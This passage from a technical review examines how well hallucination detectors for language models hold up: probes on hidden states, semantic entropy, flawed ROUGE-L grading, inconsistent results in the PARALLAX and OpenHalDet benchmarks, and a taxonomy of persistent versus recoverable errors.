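A detector can be useful if it finds signs that the model is unsure, even if it can't tell whether an answer is true. There is good evidence that probes can find such signs. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained one probe on the hidden states for the question alone, before the model had written anything. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, this probe's AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for a probe that also had access to the answer. The first probe must have been detecting something about the question,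 such as whether the model was likely to know the answer, because there was no answer yet to judge as true or false.

According to Obeso and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found directions in the hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises an entity. These directions also affect whether the model answers or abstains.

If a probe mainly detects uncertainty, it will tend to miss errors that the model makes with confidence. Semantic entropy misses these errors too, so the probe's main theoretical advantage over sampling would be much smaller.

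Some test data make it even harder to know what a probe has learned. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.986 on HaluEval and on questions from TriviaQA. In its version of TriviaQA, every correct answer is the dataset's reference answer and a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote every wrong one, so a probe could score well by recognising Gemma's style. Alvi and colleagues also translated the data into French, Bangla and Amharic, but the translations keep the same pairing, so good results on them don't rule out that the probe is recognising style.

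### How well do probes work on new material?

Orgad and colleagues found that probes often fail on questions unlike those they were trained on. They conclude that a model has several signals related to truth, rather than one general sign of error, and that a probe trained on one task may learn only the signal that matters for that task.

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found a large drop in detection performance when the subject of the questions changed. They trained SAPLMA on three general question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested it on BioASQ, a biomedical set. For comparison, they also trained it on BioASQ. The table gives AUROCs on BioASQ. The last column is SINdex, a detector that compares the meanings of ten sampled answers and has no probe to train.

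| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Yao and colleagues' probe, trained on general questions | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.814 |

After training on biomedical questions, SAPLMA did slightly better than sampling on three of the models and about as well on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without that training, it was not much better than guessing. The scores of MIND's classifier also dropped, from 0.73–0.78 to 0.46–0.63.

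Yao and colleagues suspected that an answer's hidden state contains a lot of information about the question, which changes with the subject. Their probe removes the part of the answer's vector that points in the same direction as the question's vector. If the question's vector were (1, 0) and the answer's were (3, 2), the probe would read only (0, 2). The probe kept most of its accuracy on BioASQ but did slightly worse than SINdex on all four models.

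Bhatnagar and colleagues report much better transfer. They trained probes on each of four question sets and tested them on the others, using the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B throughout. Most AUROCs on the other sets were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the probe had access to the answer. One of the sets, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions on professional subjects, so the tests varied.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different models, questions and probes, and Bhatnagar and colleagues did not test on BioASQ. A probe may transfer well between some question sets and badly between others. If so, good results on a few sets don't guarantee that it will work on a new one.

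Du and colleagues also report good transfer for HaloScope, but their test was easier because only the main directions had to transfer. They found these directions in answers to TriviaQA questions, used them to sort unlabelled TruthfulQA answers, and then trained a new classifier on the sorted answers. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.763, close to the original 0.786.

Probes seem to transfer less well between hallucination benchmarks. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, tried 130 designs of probes that combine several layers. He trained and tested the best of them on TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact, a set of longer texts with hidden false facts. His best F1 on HaluEval was 0.82, but the probes did not transfer to benchmarks they had not been trained on. Training on two benchmarks in turn, or freezing the layer weights after the first benchmark, helped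 only sometimes. Most of the falsehoods in all three benchmarks were written deliberately, by people or by models on request. Preiß's results therefore suggest that a probe trained on one kind of deliberately false text may not recognise another kind.

Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but that probes trained only on short answers, as many earlier ones were, did not work nearly as well on long ones. Their probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they had been trained only on invented entities.

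### Models whose hidden states are private

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because the companies that run them supply only the output. The companies could train probes for their own models, but outside researchers have to work with open models such as Llama and Qwen, and they can't check directly whether their results also apply to closed ones.

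Researchers can check a closed model's answer by feeding it into an open model and reading the open model's hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could reliably detect hallucinations in text by another. But the hidden states reflect what the open model has learned. If a large closed model correctly names an obscure person whom a smaller open model hasn't learned about, the probe may flag the name as invented.

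Researchers disagree about how much it matters which model wrote the text used to train a detector. Obeso and colleagues trained effective probes on labelled answers from a different model, and released their data so that others could do the same. Su and colleagues found a much greater loss with their detector, MIND. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the correlation between MIND's scores and human labels fell from 0.49 to 0.24 when the training text came from OPT-6.7B. The difference may be due to the labels, since Obeso and colleagues checked each entity on the web, while MIND's labels depend on whether a particular model correctly predicted the next name in an article.

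## Do the detectors' reported scores hold up under controlled tests?

In most independent tests, the better detectors beat guessing, though often by less than their makers reported. A detector's AUROC also depends on who wrote the test answers and how they were graded. Since 2025, three research groups have each compared many detectors under a single set of conditions. They found that some high scores came from faulty grading and that others may come from clues in the test data. Their tests also have faults, and some of their results conflict.

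### Grading by word overlap

To test a detector on a model's own answers, researchers first have to mark thousands of them right or wrong. Many have used ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap originally meant for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference, and the score is their harmonic mean. Researchers commonly count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

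*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of answers that this rule mislabels. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a correct 12-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. The reference answer, "1813", shares one word with that sentence, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and the score is 0.15, which labels the answer a hallucination. In the other example, the model's answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct, although the number is wrong.

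If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer has six words. The labels therefore depend partly on answer length, and a detector that reacts to length will seem to detect hallucinations.

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Their scores differed greatly for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. Mistral's accuracy was 7.8 per cent according to ROUGE-L and 39.0 per cent according to the judge.

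Three volunteers then marked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.80). ROUGE-L and the judge each flagged 95.7 per cent of the answers the volunteers marked wrong. But the volunteers agreed with only 40.1 per cent of ROUGE-L's flags, compared with 73.6 per cent of the judge's. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE-L as having high precision but missing hallucinations, which is the reverse of what these figures show.

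To study ROUGE-L's mistakes, Janiak and colleagues chose many of the 200 answers because the two graders disagreed on them, so the 40.1 per cent figure exaggerates how often ROUGE-L is wrong. Over all the answers to three question sets, the judge agreed with 63 per cent of ROUGE-L's flags for Mistral and 73 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The study is good evidence that the judge is more accurate than ROUGE-L where the two differ, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers.

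They then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives average AUROCs over NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama-3.1-8B, judge's labels | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral-7B, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
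| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that performance drops steeply for all methods. With the judge's labels, it did for EigenScore, and for perplexity on Mistral, but three of the four detectors did slightly better on Llama. Semantic entropy was the best of the four on both models with those labels. Its average of 0.790 in *Nature* doesn't depend on word overlap, because Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the answers.

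The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9 per cent. This figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The difference of 0.268 is 45.9 per cent of the lower value, but only 31.5 per cent of the starting value. Since guessing scores 0.5, perplexity's lead over guessing is a more useful measure, and it fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

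### How much does length explain?

Answer length beat every detector in the study on both models when the labels came from ROUGE-L. With the judge's labels, it scored about 0.64, clearly below semantic entropy but above perplexity on Mistral.

Length did better when the prompt included five examples of short answers. The average length of ten sampled answers then had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy still scored higher on average, but Janiak and colleagues write that length can rival or exceed it, which is true on some question sets, such as SQuAD with Mistral (0.705 against 0.698).

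They suggest that a model elaborates to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that one error leads to others. Refusals may also contribute, because the study counts them as hallucinations and a sentence declining to answer is longer than a name. With the examples in the prompt, Llama refused 19 per cent of the NQ-Open questions. But Mistral refused only 3 per cent, and the length of its answers still had an AUROC of 0.664, so refusals can't be the whole explanation.

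EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. EigenScore may still measure more than length, since an unsure model might write answers that are both longer and more varied. But the high correlation makes length a useful baseline, because a detector that can't beat it isn't worth the extra computation.

### What the text control in PARALLAX measures

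Hussain and Kantarcioglu looked for a different problem in the benchmarks, whose text might reveal which answers are false. In PARALLAX, they tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, RAGTruth, HaluBench, a medical set and a legal set.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control compares answer texts without using a language model. It turns each answer into a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and measures how similar two lists are. The similarity is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if the answers have no words in common. The control's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal set, 0.71 on the medical set and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that a detector with a similar AUROC may also be relying on the wording.

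The published formula has a problem, however. It is

score = similarity(false answer, reference answer),

which has the same value whichever of the two answers the detector is checking. In HaluEval's question about the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre, the formula compares "Labour Party" with "Conservative" and gives 0 for both. It could not separate right answers from false ones, so the 0.98 must come from some other calculation. They may have compared the answer being checked with the reference. That would give 1 for "Conservative" and 0 for "Labour Party", a perfect result, but only because the control has the answer key.

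Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider this a fair control because, they say, the prompts for four of the datasets contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Their diagram shows the two answers labelled as such. But HaluEval normally shows the model only one of the two answers, and TruthfulQA's main task has the model write its own.

The 0.98 score therefore shows what can happen when a prompt gives away the answer. It doesn't show that a detector can recognise HaluEval's false answers from their wording when it sees one at a time. Single answers probably do contain some clues, since Janiak and colleagues found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval also tend to be longer. A better control would train a simple classifier on the words of single answers, without access to the reference.

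The best evidence in PARALLAX that supplied answers inflate scores comes from DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, which is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' DRIFT. The probe reads the differences between hidden states at four layers, from 60 to 85 per cent of the way through the model. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Clues in the supplied text could explain the drop, but a model's own mistakes may simply be harder to detect, because the model may not have learned the right answer.

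### High scores on HaluBench, low ones on RAGTruth

Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench and RAGTruth as the fairest of their six tests because they believe models freely wrote the answers in both. The table gives some of their AUROCs with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT (Hussain and Kantarcioglu's) | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Variation in hidden states over ten samples | 0.82 | 0.78 |
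| PRISM, a probe that adds a prompt about truth | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Text control | 0.77 | Not tested |
| MIND | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two leading probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, also did well on HaluBench with eleven other models. Across all twelve models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, both probes averaged 0.879, while SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.557. A version of DRIFT that reads the layers directly, instead of the differences between them, averaged 0.883, so taking the differences seems to add nothing.

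It is less clear what the probes detected. Almost all the false answers in HaluBench were written on request, and the text control scored 0.77 there, although the paper's text gives about 0.50. The best single method did about as well on HaluBench with 20 training examples as with the full training set, so the signal it learned must be prominent. That signal could be a contradiction between the answer and the passage, which a detector should find, or the style of the altered answers.

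The HaluBench and RAGTruth labels apply only to the stored answers, so Llama-3.3-70B must have read answers that other models or people had written, including RAGTruth responses from much older models. This puts semantic entropy and EigenScore at a disadvantage, because they score the question and not the stored answer. Their low scores here are weak evidence of how well they would detect the model's own errors. But SelfCheckGPT compares its samples with the stored answer, so its score of 0.54 on HaluBench is a more serious failure.

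Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists PRISM at 0.39 and activation variance at 0.78. Activation variance is their name for a classifier trained on how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers. If the 0.78 is correct, at least one method works on RAGTruth. They don't explain why their summary leaves out that score.

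Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. DRIFT's AUROC on the medical set is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in an appendix. On HaluBench, it is 0.915 in one table and 0.804 in another.

The RAGTruth test was also small. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 responses and describe keeping 20 per cent of each dataset for testing. That would leave about 100 responses, about 31 of them containing hallucinations if the overall proportion was 153 in 500. With so few responses, chance can move an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.12 in either direction. SAPLMA's score of 0.46 is therefore compatible with guessing or a weak signal, but not with a strong one.

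### OpenHalDet's comparison by access and by task

In OpenHalDet, each model writes its own answers and GPT-4o-mini labels them. Li and colleagues left out the abstentions. All 16 detectors scored the same answers, and those that rely on sampling used the same five samples per question. The detectors that need training were trained on 60 per cent of each dataset, and 20 per cent was kept for testing.

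The table gives average AUROCs over the 17 datasets for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Access | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | White-box | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND's classifier | White-box | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | Gray-box | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | Gray-box | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
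| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Black-box | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| EigenScore | White-box | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Contrast-consistent search | White-box | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

More access to the model helped little on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, the black-box, gray-box and white-box detectors averaged 0.676, 0.678 and 0.691. With Llama-3.2-3B, the white-box average was the lowest of the three. But these averages combine very different methods. For example, SAPLMA and contrast-consistent search both read hidden states, yet their scores are at opposite ends of the table.

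Training on labelled answers made more difference. The four best detectors on Llama-3.1-8B were all probes trained on correctness labels, with averages between 0.76 and 0.78. Perplexity, the best detector without training, averaged 0.73. The four probes include MIND and the semantic entropy probe, whose original versions need no such labels, so these results are weak evidence of how well the original versions work.

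The probes' training and test answers came from the same dataset, which is the easiest case for a probe. OpenHalDet doesn't test the harder case of a new subject, where Yao and colleagues found that SAPLMA's performance fell almost to chance.

Performance also varied greatly by task, as these AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B show.

| Task | SAPLMA | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Semantic entropy |
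|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (eight datasets) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.625 |
| RAGTruth | 0.780 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.513 |
| Summaries | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.521 |
| Mathematics | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.509 |
| Science problems | 0.699 | 0.645 | 0.526 | 0.613 |
| Programming | 0.712 | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.666 |
| Choosing and calling a software tool | 0.932 | 0.832 | 0.665 | 0.602 |
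| Reading questions in several languages | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.661 | 0.648 |

No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models. SAPLMA did best on tool calls, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93, but a wrong tool call has a fixed format and may have little in common with an invented fact. With Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scored 0.79 on the multilingual questions and SAPLMA scored only 0.68.

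Some of these differences could be due to chance. HumanEval, one of the two programming sets, had only 33 test answers, and SAPLMA's AUROC on it with Llama-3.2-3B was 0.78, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94.

HaloScope's results also seem to contain a mistake. Its AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B match to a hundredth of a percentage point on nine of the 17 datasets. The two models wrote different answers, so nine such matches would be very unlikely by chance.

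### Why no score falls below 0.5

No AUROC in OpenHalDet's main results is below 0.5. That is odd, because many of them are close to 0.5, and a detector that guesses should score below 0.5 about half the time.

This can happen because Li and colleagues use the full test set to choose the direction of the scores for each detector and dataset. They describe this rule in an appendix on statistical uncertainty and write that the main results follow it too. They apparently reverse a detector's scores whenever high scores go with correct answers, which turns an AUROC of 0.40 into 0.60. A user can't do this without knowing which answers are wrong.

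The rule inflates the scores of useless detectors, especially on small test sets. After the reversal, random guessing would score about 0.51 on average on TriviaQA's nearly 2,000 test answers and about 0.59 on HumanEval's 33.

OpenHalDet's rule also hides when a detector works in opposite directions on different datasets. In PARALLAX, for example, activation variance had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, because Llama's hidden states varied less for popular myths than for true answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report the 0.27 and mention that reversing the scores would give 0.73. Under OpenHalDet's rule, only the 0.73 would appear, next to an unreversed 0.82 for HaluBench. A user would see two good results without knowing whether a high score meant a right or wrong answer.

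The rule helps the weakest detectors most. It helps the trained probes little, because they learn the direction from labelled examples and mostly score well above 0.5. OpenHalDet may therefore understate the probes' lead over methods such as contrast-consistent search.

No AUROC in Janiak and colleagues' tables is below 0.5 either, and a similar reversal may explain their 45.9 per cent. On Mistral, they found that longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42). ROUGE-L mostly marked long answers wrong, so treating high perplexity as a sign of hallucination should have given an AUROC below 0.5. The reported 0.852 makes more sense if low perplexity was treated as the sign instead. In that case the detector was mostly measuring length, and its scores were read in the opposite direction from the one its inventors intended.

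### What the detectors cost

Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity took an average of 4.5 seconds per dataset and SAPLMA 4.6 seconds. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT 441, and both spent almost all of that time generating five extra answers per question. Self-evaluation, which needs one extra reply, took 174 seconds. The 5.1 seconds reported for SAR, another sampling method, probably leaves out the time needed to generate the samples, since SAR uses the same five.

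The AUROCs in the cost table can be misleading. Perplexity scores 0.773 there and SAPLMA 0.583, but in the full tests SAPLMA did better, averaging 0.725 on the same four datasets against 0.673 for perplexity. With 100 examples, SAPLMA had about 60 for training and 20 for testing. Sixty labelled answers may be too few to train a probe, though with such small tests the reversal could also be chance.

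### Can probes detect hallucinations in RAGTruth?

PARALLAX and OpenHalDet both report scores on RAGTruth, but their tests have little in common beyond the benchmark's name. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in PARALLAX and between 0.70 and 0.78 in OpenHalDet, depending on the model. PRISM's scores are further apart, at 0.39 with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.80 with Llama-3.1-8B.

| | PARALLAX | OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|
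| Who wrote the answers | Older models | The model whose hidden states the probe reads |
| Who labelled them | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| Model the probe reads | Llama-3.3-70B | Two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Training data | About 400 responses | 60 per cent of the dataset |

One obvious possible explanation is which model wrote the answers. When a model writes an answer, its hidden states may contain signs of its own uncertainty. When it reads an old response from Llama 2, its hidden states may show no uncertainty about a detail that Llama 2 invented. But Obeso and colleagues found that a probe could detect hallucinations in another model's text, so the difference in who wrote the answers can't explain everything.

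The labels could matter as much. RAGTruth's annotators marked every unsupported span, including small details. GPT-4o-mini judged each new response as a whole, and Li and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with it on these responses. A probe trained on a judge's labels can also learn the judge's biases, and will then score well when the same judge labels the test responses.

A third possibility is that OpenHalDet's probes partly recognised the type of task. Business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than RAGTruth's other responses. A detector that flagged every business description and nothing else, without checking any of them for errors, would have an AUROC of about 0.68 on the original labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering. If they left out the business descriptions, their probes couldn't have used this shortcut.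 Li and colleagues don't break their RAGTruth results down by task, so the shortcut could account for part of their 0.78.

Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. One could test them directly by training the same probe on old and new responses, with human labels for both, and reporting each task separately. Niu and colleagues' trained judge model reached an F1 of 78.7 per cent on RAGTruth by comparing the responses with their sources, so the low scores in PARALLAX don't show that RAGTruth's errors are undetectable.

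### Why semantic entropy's scores differ

Semantic entropy with Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.760 in Janiak and colleagues' study and 0.625 on OpenHalDet's question sets. In both studies, Llama wrote the answers and GPT-4o-mini labeled them, so neither the answering model nor the judge can explain the gap.

The question sets account for some of the difference. Janiak and colleagues averaged over three sets of factual questions. OpenHalDet's eight sets include multiple-choice questions, which suit semantic entropy badly because a reply may be only an option letter, such as "B", with no meaning for an entailment model to compare. Li and colleagues describe replacing the letters with the text of the options for SelfCheckGPT, but don't mention doing so for semantic entropy. Both studies use SQuAD, but Janiak and colleagues left out the passage that contains the answer, while OpenHalDet includes it.

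TriviaQA is the closest match, and the gap remains there. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Detector | Janiak and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| EigenScore | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Differences in how the studies treat refusals can't explain this. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations and OpenHalDet excludes them, but Llama refused only 39 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions in the first study.

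The number of samples probably isn't the main reason either, although Janiak and colleagues used ten and Li and colleagues used five. EigenScore also depends on sampling, and its score was the same in both studies. In OpenHalDet, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.92 with the same five samples on which semantic entropy scored 0.71. SelfCheckGPT has the advantage of checking a particular answer, but its score shows that the samples contained plenty of useful information.

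The way Li and colleagues calculate semantic entropy is a more likely cause. They weight each sample by the probability of the whole answer, and their description doesn't include the length normalisation that Farquhar and colleagues apply. Suppose two contradictory samples have four and 20 tokens, and every token has a probability of 0.8. The short answer is about 36 times as probable, so it gets 97 per cent of the weight. The semantic entropy is then 0.13, low enough to make the model look almost certain. Counting the samples equally would give 0.69. The weighting could also explain why semantic entropy scored only 0.51 on mathematics, where answers include several steps of working.

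Longer answers may be grouped wrongly too, because an extra detail can put two matching answers in separate groups. Janiak and colleagues told the model to answer as briefly as possible, while OpenHalDet's standard prompt for questions has no such instruction. Li and colleagues also replaced the usual entailment model because it didn't work with their software.

These explanations are plausible but untested. Comparing the two calculations on the same TriviaQA samples, with short answers and then with long ones, would show how much of the gap comes from the weighting and how much from the grouping. Until someone does this, OpenHalDet's low scores are weak evidence against semantic entropy as Farquhar and colleagues designed it.

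## Which hallucinations do the detectors miss?

Detectors do worst on wrong answers that the model gives without signs of uncertainty. A single AUROC hides this weakness because it averages over every kind of error. Kim and colleagues therefore sort wrong answers by how the model responds to other forms of the same question, then check which kinds existing methods catch.

### Asking the same question in other ways

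The test starts from a question that a model has answered wrongly. Kim and colleagues prepare 30 rewordings that keep the meaning and add no hints. They combine each rewording with each of three instructions, such as one to output only the answer, and each of five sampling settings, for 450 further attempts.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the national animal of Greenland?" and answers "Arctic fox" instead of "polar bear". The table shows three possible sets of further replies and the label each set would receive.

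| Further replies | Label |
|---|---|
| "Arctic fox", "I don't know", "Polar bear" | Recoverable error |
| "Arctic fox", "Musk ox", "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Arctic fox", "Musk ox", "Arctic fox" | Persistent error |

An error is recoverable if at least one reply is right. If no reply is right but at least one admits doubt, the question falls under expressed uncertainty. If every reply is wrong and none admits doubt, the error is persistent.

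Kim and colleagues call a recoverable error a "semantic illusion", a term from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a recoverable error suggests that the model has the knowledge but misapplied it, while a persistent error suggests that the model lacks the knowledge or can't access it. Expressed uncertainty doesn't count as hallucination in this scheme, because it warns the reader.

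### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues call persistent errors confabulations, the word Farquhar and colleagues use for arbitrary errors. In medicine, confabulations are false stories that some patients use to fill gaps in their memory. Kim and colleagues chose the word because they think persistent errors also come from missing knowledge.

The two definitions overlap because an error counts as persistent if the model is wrong every time, even if its wrong answers differ. The table assumes that the model never expresses uncertainty.

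| Replies over many attempts | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Confabulation for Kim and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Different wrong answers, never the right one | Yes | Yes |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Yes | No |
| The same wrong answer every time | No | Yes |

Semantic entropy can catch the errors in the first row. Only the errors in the third row, where all the samples agree, are certain to have a semantic entropy of 0. A claim that a detector "finds confabulations" could therefore mean nearly opposite things. Kim and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, although one of them, Yarin Gal, co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced semantic entropy.

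### How many researchers require confidence?

Kim and colleagues audited how 91 papers on text models use the word "hallucination". The papers all have the word in their titles and appeared at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35 per cent) define a hallucination as an error that is confident or plausible. Another 36 count any factual error, 19 count unfaithful output and four count output that contradicts itself. The SelfCheckGPT, INSIDE and HaloScope papers are among the 32, but Kim and colleagues found that all three use uncertainty as a stand-in for hallucination. The audit left out both of the main papers on semantic entropy because papers were selected by title and conference.

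In a separate survey of 24 first authors on hallucination papers, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so. They answered before seeing the new scheme, so it was less likely to have influenced their answers. But the sample is small, and authors who care about definitions may have been more willing to reply. Even if the 24 were a random sample, the true share who agree could be from about 80 to 99 per cent.

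### What the methods caught

Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including SelfCheckGPT, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without outside sources. The researchers labelled the wrong answers twice, the second time with an added instruction that invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

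The table covers the seven methods that rely on some measure of uncertainty. The shares are based on ten rewordings of each question. The last column gives the share of detected errors that the methods corrected.

| Invited to admit doubt? | Kind of wrong answer | Share of wrong answers | Average hallucination score | Missed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Persistent | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% | 3.9% |
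| No | Recoverable | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| No | Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Yes | Persistent | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% | 2.2% |
| Yes | Recoverable | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Yes | Expressed uncertainty | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% | 0.4% |

Under both labellings, the methods gave the highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, and missed them least often. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because, by their definition, these answers aren't hallucinations.

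That conclusion goes too far. The methods used only the original question, so the invitation changed the labels but not the answers being tested. It moved most of the persistent errors into the expressed-uncertainty group. The model had answered those questions wrongly and expressed doubt only when invited to, so a user would want a detector to flag the answers. The miss rates fit this reading. Putting the 32 per cent and the 4 per cent back together gives a combined miss rate of about 33 per cent, close to the 34.2 per cent for persistent errors before the invitation.

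The detectors did miss a larger share of the errors that the model maintained even when given the option to express uncertainty. They missed about half of these, compared with about a third of the other errors. But this result is based on only 4 per cent of the wrong answers, and results varied widely between methods (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points).

Without the invitation, persistent errors were barely harder to detect than recoverable ones. The seven methods in the table missed the two kinds about equally often, and across all methods the detection rate was 6 per cent lower for persistent errors. These figures also exclude false alarms.

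The difference in correction is much larger. The seven methods corrected about 30 per cent of the recoverable errors they detected but almost none of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better, correcting about 20 per cent of persistent errors. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since an error counts as persistent only after rewording and resampling have failed to correct it. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings or the labels, and that the gap also appears in methods that don't reword anything. The reply is most convincing for methods that alter hidden states, because the labelling test doesn't alter them.

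### Do hidden states help with persistent errors?

Kim and colleagues also compared the kinds of signal the methods use. The model's written statements about its own confidence were the best signal for detecting expressed uncertainty and the worst for detecting persistent errors. Signals from inside the model, such as hidden states, detected persistent errors better than the other uncertainty signals did, and detected them more often than recoverable errors. This held for every number of rewordings from one to 30.

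The result makes sense, because a confidently worded answer expresses no doubt but the model's internal signals may still differ. The evidence is thin, however, because Kim and colleagues plot the comparison without tabulating the figures and include only four methods that use internal signals and two that use written confidence. One method, UQ Heads, belongs to both groups.

### Confident errors on facts the model knows

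A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in seven Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly all six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. They then asked the same questions again after a different opening text. One opening imitates a child asking for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

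Some answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues used three measures to decide which of these errors were confident: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors fell on the confident side of the threshold.

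Any threshold will leave some errors on the wrong side unless the measure separates right and wrong answers perfectly, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors are a distinct kind. Comparing the two openings gives better evidence. With semantic entropy as the measure, Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA under the two openings overlapped by 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. The same questions therefore produced confident errors under both openings more often than chance would explain.

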